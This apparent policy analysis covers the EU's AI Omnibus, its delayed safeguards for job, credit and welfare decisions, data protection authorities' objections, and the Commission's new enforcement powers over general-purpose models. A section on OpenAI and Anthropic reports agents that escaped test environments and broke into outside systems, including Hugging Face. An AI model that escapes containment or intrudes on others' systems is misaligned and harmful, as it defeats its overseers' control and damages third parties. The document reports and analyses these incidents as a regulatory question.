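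Ferrando and colleagues report a much higher figure, about 70%, because their survey counts firms that have only experimented with AI. Only 7% described their use as significant. Firms mostly pay for AI from their own funds, and the euro area's bank-based financial system may be poorly suited to funding it. In 2025, digital investment made up about 13% of all investment in the euro area and 27% in the United States. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* adds that small companies lack budgets for AI projects and three American providers hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

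Wider AI adoption would not necessarily make firms more competitive. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in average productivity between firms that use AI and firms that do not. However, AI users reported higher productivity in technology and research, where firms are also most likely to develop their own AI. Any productivity gains from the AI Omnibus may therefore appear first among developers, who have more to gain from its changes than firms that only use AI.

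The same survey included a randomised trial of a much cheaper way to encourage investment. Researchers told some firms what share of their competitors had invested in AI. About 80% of firms had underestimated this share, and the average firm's guess was wrong by 18 percentage points. Firms that learned the true figure raised their planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points. For comparison, the average firm in the survey planned to put 9% of its investment into AI over the next year.

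## Do the changes, and the way they were made, weaken protection?

The AI Omnibus reduces protection mainly by postponing it. People whose applications for jobs, loans or benefits go through an AI system must wait sixteen months longer for the high-risk safeguards, and some systems on sale before then may never have to meet them. Lawmakers left most of the safeguards intact and corrected several of the Commission's weaker proposals. But the Commission had proposed the changes without a full assessment of their effects.

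The most detailed objections came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, they supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights.

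### The longer wait for safeguards

The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for a delay were "at least partially objective". But they worried about its effect on people's rights while AI was changing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that AI will rank them, though a developer may need one to know how to test its software.

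Lawmakers postponed all these duties together. Late standards are a good reason to delay developers' technical duties, but a weaker reason to delay the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. An employer has to know that its software is high-risk before it can say so, and official guidance on this was late, but Annex III already lists sorting job applications as a high-risk use.

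The delay probably deprives people of less than sixteen months of full protection, because governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. It still removes some protection, since some companies comply before anyone inspects them and people who are harmed can cite a breach in court.

The delay also postpones the fundamental rights impact assessment for welfare and credit. Article 27 requires public bodies and companies that score people's creditworthiness to consider in advance how a high-risk system could harm people. A welfare office, for instance, would have to work out who might wrongly lose benefits and how they could complain. It can skip this step until December 2027, although the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data.

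The EU's final text also lets these organisations reuse parts of their GDPR assessment in the new assessment. This sensibly avoids duplication, but an office could copy an old document about data security and never ask whether the system treats claimants fairly.

### Systems that stay outside the rules

The EDPB and EDPS objected as early as 2021 to exempting AI systems already on the market. They have since pointed out that the delay extends this exemption to more systems.

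The effect differs between public and private users. Suppose a credit-scoring program for banks and a program for welfare offices both go on sale in November 2027. If neither design changes much, the welfare program has to comply by August 2030, but the credit-scoring program never does. A person refused a loan may therefore have less protection in 2031 than a person refused housing benefit, even if the two programs work the same way.

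Lawmakers defended the exemption as a way to give providers enough time. Product law often exempts older goods too, and few people would want existing lifts rebuilt whenever a safety rule changes. The comparison is weaker for software, because a developer can keep selling new copies of an exempt program at almost no cost.

### Sensitive data

The GDPR generally forbids companies from using data on people's ethnicity, health or religion. A wider permission to use it for bias checks creates a risk of leaks and misuse, especially if a company has to collect data it did not already hold. The EDPB and EDPS still supported the wider permission in principle. They reasoned that uncorrected bias may threaten many more people than the check, since it affects everyone the system is later used to assess.

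They objected to two features of the Commission's draft. It weakened the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and it gave no examples of lower-risk systems whose bias would be serious enough to justify using such data. Lawmakers restored the stricter test and added an example in recital 9, a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. A city that suspects its software rejects market traders from one ethnic group more often may now be able to use such data to check.

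These changes answer most of the objection. A company still makes the first judgement about whether it needs the data, but it has to record its reasons, and data protection authorities can review them.

### Protection under product law

Civil society groups and Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had worried that product-safety laws would protect people less well than the AI Act. In the end, only machinery left the Act's direct scope.

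The AI Act duties that the Commission must carry over into machine-safety law cover machines and their manufacturers, but not the employers who use the machines. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it no longer applies to a factory robot's safety camera. Workers keep some protection because EU workplace-safety law already requires employers to consult them about new technology, though that law was not written with AI in mind.

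Medical devices, toys and lifts keep more of the AI Act's protection. The Commission can switch off duplicate duties only for the system and the companies that supply it, so a hospital that uses diagnostic software still has its duties as a deployer. Unless the Commission acts, the AI Act applies in full.

Duties on bias may be the hardest to compare. If a program for detecting skin cancer misses more tumours on dark skin, medical device law would treat this as a problem of safety and performance, and the AI Act would also treat it as a problem of biased data. The Commission will have to decide whether the clinical tests under medical device law would find the fault as reliably as the AI Act's data checks.

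### What the data protection authorities obtained

Lawmakers accepted most of the requests on sensitive data and on the authorities' own role, but not the main request on timing.

| Request or concern of EDPB and EDPS | Final text |
|---|---|
| Use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" | Accepted |
| Give examples of lower-risk systems that justify using it | One example |
| Keep registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Accepted, but providers no longer publish their reasons |
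| Keep companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | Softer duty, with practical examples from the Commission |
| Start some high-risk duties on the original date | Rejected |
| A movable start date may undermine legal certainty | Fixed dates |
| Do not simplify product-safety duties according to company size | Rejected; more companies get relief |
| Involve data protection authorities in the EU-level sandbox | Accepted; the Commission will settle the details |
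| Make the EDPB an observer on the European AI Board, where governments coordinate | Not adopted |
| Protect data protection authorities' existing powers to demand information | Accepted |

Lawmakers kept registration, but the public entry will no longer include a provider's reasons for claiming an exemption, so registration offers less protection than it appears to. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that ending registration would encourage providers "to unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". They particularly valued the published reasons, because an employer could read them before buying a system and a provider with a weak reason would risk its reputation.

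The EDPB and EDPS argued that a company's headcount is a poor guide to the harm its AI can cause, because software can spread far beyond the firm that makes it. The danger seems small because the size-based reliefs mostly concern paperwork, unless the Commission's simplified form leaves out information that an inspector needs to find a fault.

### A rejected applicant in February 2027

Suppose a woman applies for an office job in February 2027. The employer's software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. She ranks 212th and is rejected. She suspects that the software marked her down for taking two years off to look after her children.

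| AI Act safeguard | In force in February 2027? | Her nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The employer tells her that a high-risk system is involved | No | GDPR information on how the employer uses her data |
| The developer tests the software for bias and documents the results | No | Equality law, which forbids a discriminatory result but does not require this test |
| A trained person oversees the ranking | No | GDPR right to human review, if the decision was fully automated |
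| The employer keeps the software's logs for at least six months | No | GDPR right to a copy of her own data |
| The employer explains the AI's role in the decision | Unclear | GDPR right to an explanation, if the decision was fully automated |
| Nobody uses AI to read her emotions in a video interview | Yes | – |
| A chatbot that interviews her identifies itself as AI | Yes | – |

The way lawmakers arranged the delay makes it unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. The right comes from Article 86, which recital 40 does not list among the postponed parts of the Act. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. The employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, and a court might have to settle the question.

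Under the GDPR, she can start by asking the employer for a copy of her data, including her ranking, and the employer normally has to answer within a month. She may have stronger rights under Article 22, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or her consent, she can ask for a human to review it and can contest the result.

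The employer may reply that a recruiter made the final choice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant could argue the same about her ranking, since no recruiter read her CV. Her case would be much weaker if the recruiter had read all 400 CVs and used the ranking only as a guide. The pending data omnibus would also reword Article 22. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* that the authorities want the article to remain a prohibition with exceptions.

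Equality law may help her too. If the software penalises career breaks, it may put women at a disadvantage, which is illegal unless the employer can justify it. She first has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

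She therefore has several ways to challenge the decision in February 2027 but little evidence, because the AI Act's duties to produce it do not yet apply.

A year later, her position would depend on when the software went on sale. If it went on sale after the rules started, the developer would have to hold test results and documentation. She could not demand them herself, but a national equality body could request them through the authority that supervises AI systems. The original Act let such bodies ask the company directly. The EDPB and EDPS feared the new route could be slower, so lawmakers required the supervising authority to respond without undue delay. If the software was on sale before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since, she would be little better off than before.

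### Did the Commission prepare the bill properly?

The Commission's "Better Regulation" rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation for a bill that is likely to have significant effects and leaves a choice between options. The Commission skipped the assessment on the grounds that the AI Omnibus was technical, but that reason is hard to accept for the registration duty. Abolishing that duty would have saved companies at most €148,500 a year, a saving the EDPB and the EDPS called negligible. A proper comparison would have weighed that saving against the loss of accountability.

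The Commission had prepared earlier simplification bills with even less care. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Civil society groups had complained to her about three sets of urgent proposals, on companies' sustainability duties (part of the first omnibus), farm policy and migrant smuggling. She concluded that the Commission's shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. She published this finding in her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus.

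For the sustainability bill, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The only record of the decision to skip an impact assessment was an email that gave no reason. For the farm bill, officials consulted four farming organisations and no environmental groups, then published the supporting evidence seven months after the bill became law.

The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions in urgent cases. It cited the Draghi report as evidence that competitiveness was urgent. The European Ombudsman answered that a priority is not the same as an emergency. The Commission's reasoning would let its leaders make any bill urgent by deciding that it was.

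Anjinho did not investigate the AI Omnibus, and the Commission handled it better in some respects. It held a public call for evidence and published its supporting analysis on the same day as the bill. The August 2026 deadline also gave it a reason to move quickly on the postponement, but not on the changes to the register and AI literacy.

Some of the same weaknesses remained. People who answered the call for evidence could not comment on the Commission's chosen options because it had not yet published them. The survey behind the Commission's two largest savings estimates went only to companies, which know their own costs best but cannot easily judge what a job applicant loses when a safeguard is delayed.

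Parliament and the Council made up for part of this. The data protection authorities gave their opinion seven weeks before the Council settled its position, and lawmakers then reversed or softened several of the proposals the authorities had criticised. The power to switch off duplicate duties got much less scrutiny because it emerged only in the closed talks, months after that opinion.

The Commission promised the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it would record and explain each exception to its rules. In April it listed the factors that can make a bill urgent, including crises, legal deadlines and "political context". It also plans to publish its evidence within three months of proposing an urgent bill. That deadline would have been too late for the farm bill, which Parliament and the Council passed in two months.

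The complainants wanted urgency limited to cases such as natural disasters and health emergencies. They also objected that the commissioner for simplification decides which bills may skip the usual steps, even for bills that commissioner is responsible for. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, said the Commission "cannot use political whims as a shortcut around evidence".

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 23 June 2026, a week after Parliament approved the AI Omnibus. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she welcomed the Commission's promises but found the term "political context" too vague. She also warned that urgent procedures could become the usual way of making EU law.

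She also could not yet judge the Commission's planned new category of "targeted initiatives", bills that make an existing law work better without significantly changing its aims. The Commission may apply its rules differently to these bills. It could easily have described the AI Omnibus that way, and future amendments to the AI Act may also qualify.

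## What else is the EU doing about AI besides simplifying its rules?

Six days after the AI Omnibus took effect, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has since questioned the leading developers, and in early December 2026 it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU also wants to build much more computing power for AI, but that work has moved more slowly than the changes to its laws.

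### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to penalise developers that ignore these duties, through its AI Office. The duties are strictest for models that pose systemic risk. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), developers of these models must address dangers including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and AI that escapes human control.

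| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers, and fine a developer that refuses or misleads it |
| Evaluate a model | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Require changes | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Act urgently | Keep a model off the market for the time being if it sees a risk of serious harm and a probable breach |
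| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. The Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure for evaluating AI models. Officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and more access than the developer gives its own staff. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they did, presumably because a company that knew the tests could prepare its model for them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they worked for any AI developer in the previous twelve months.

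The Commission can use these powers without opening formal proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can fine a developer up to five years after the conduct, and any step in the investigation interrupts that period.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology, explained the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies,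 but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

The Commission sent a second set of questions, on copyright, to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered its informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

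The AI Office will need experts to check the answers, but it has few. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office must also supervise the AI systems that the AI Omnibus assigned to it.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). According to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

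### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of those incidents happened during safety or capability tests in the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The other involved a model built by Anthropic, which broke into systems belonging to three organisations outside the company.

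OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission's questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The same day, she urged AI companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

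On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law, and the Commission can close a case without a fine.

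### Does the AI Act cover accidents during testing?

Some lawyers say the AI Act does not apply to what an unreleased model does in a test, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken other laws, such as those against hacking, but not the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of this point.

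The Commission has two possible replies based on the text of the Act. The first is that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real organisations. This argument looks weak because the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data, and neither company meant to test its model on outsiders. Anthropic said in September that a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet.

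The second reply is better because Article 55 tells developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. They can hardly do that if their duties begin only after development ends. People familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that a general exclusion at the start of the Act limits everything after it, including Article 55.

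The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have a much easier case if a company was testing a model it already sold. OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the Hugging Face breach would be retroactive, because it disclosed the breach in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

If the Commission loses this argument, the Act would not require developers to contain a model before they release it. That would be a serious gap, because a capable agent can do damage as soon as it has an internet connection. The AI Omnibus did not address the exclusion, so closing the gap would require amending the Act again.

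### The AI gigafactories

Draghi wanted start-ups to have more access to public supercomputers. The EU's largest such project is a plan for seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for developing advanced AI. Each would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips and would be about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU has 19 AI data centres and that the seven gigafactories would more than double its computing power.

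The Commission wants €10 billion of public money for AI gigafactories to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The public share combines EU funds with matching contributions from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. When bidding opened on 30 July 2026, only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). The Commission hoped the gigafactories would be running by mid-2028.

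By October nobody had submitted a bid for an AI gigafactory, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies had shown strong interest in an earlier round, but a bid commits a company to a project worth more than €4 billion on average.

Bidders are probably hesitating partly because they cannot be sure of the public money. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, blames the delay on a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Running costs are another problem, because a data centre with 100,000 AI chips uses a lot of electricity, which is expensive in Europe.

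The gigafactories would only partly reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, since their chips would still be American. But they could help a European developer more than most of the AI Omnibus does, because a shorter documentation form does not help a start-up that cannot rent enough computing power to train its model.

### The €500 billion question in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton briefed them. A note prepared for the meeting warned that Europe relied on overseas suppliers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

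Von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for its technological sovereignty, and promised a financing proposal (Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026)). The money would pay for, among other things, more computing power and European frontier models. It would come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget (trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026)). Draghi had also wanted common EU debt for joint projects, which is politically harder because governments would share responsibility for repaying it.

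The €500 billion is an estimate of need and a poor guide to what Europe will spend. It is also hard to compare with Draghi's investment gap of €750–800 billion, which was an annual figure for the whole economy. The gigafactories are a firmer plan, and their full €30 billion would cover about 4% of one year of that gap. Research funding comes closer to the €200 billion Draghi asked for. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next seven-year research programme, but member states and Parliament have to agree the budget first.

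At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI published a blueprint that would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. It would concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, much as Draghi had proposed AI models for particular industries. The target is demanding because other regions are building too, and Europe's share will rise only if its capacity grows faster than theirs. Even if the gigafactories open on time in mid-2028, there will be little time to build much else before 2030.

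### How much of Draghi's programme is in place?

The European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, divides the Draghi report into 383 recommendations and tracks the EU's progress on each in its *Draghi Observatory & Implementation Index*. In September 2025, a year after the report, it found that the EU had fully carried out 43 of them (11.2%) and partly carried out another 77. The EU was working on 176 and had not acted on 87.

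The count gives only a rough picture. A change to a reporting form and a new source of investment worth billions each count as one recommendation, so the total can rise quickly while the expensive work waits. It also predates the AI Omnibus. More recent events allow a comparison by type of reform:

| Area | What Draghi wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Less reporting, simpler GDPR rules, regular reviews of AI rules | Several omnibus laws in force, including the AI Omnibus; data omnibus under negotiation |
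| Investment | €750–800 billion more a year, partly from common debt | €30 billion gigafactory plan without bids in October; next EU budget in dispute |
| Single market | Fewer national barriers and joined-up capital markets | Von der Leyen aims to complete the single market by the end of 2027 |

Progress on rules has been faster, though uneven. Early in 2026, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), counted three of the ten omnibuses as adopted. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law. The gigafactories also needed a legal change, which ministers agreed to in December 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Research and space), 9 December 2025* (2025). The Commission then took almost eight more months to open the bidding.

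A simplification law needs votes in Parliament and the Council, but a data centre also needs land, electricity, a company willing to risk its own money, and governments willing to pay their share. Completing the single market is difficult because each country has to give up rules that somebody at home wants to keep. In June 2026 von der Leyen said a progress report showed that the EU was "well on [its] way" to completing it, though she was assessing her own programme (Council of the EU, 2026). The member states' decision to replace the proposed EU portal for reporting cyberattacks with 27 national ones suggests that the remaining work will be hard.

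### How officials connect simplification and enforcement

Virkkunen is in charge of both. In October she told an audience in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". In November she announced a "deep cleaning" of digital law, and the Commission describes simplification, implementation and enforcement as parts of the same job. It also presents the AI Act and its plans for computing power as one package, meant to make AI safe and increase investment in it.

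The two policies are consistent up to a point, because they mostly affect different companies. The delay helps the developer of a CV-sorting tool, while the AI Office's questions go to a small number of developers with the most advanced models. In Dublin, European Council President António Costa likewise called for faster adoption of AI and more investment, but also stressed supervision. Leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027.

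Both policies involve the national authorities, whose late appointment was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission again warned, as enforcement began in August, that enforcement would depend on governments appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.
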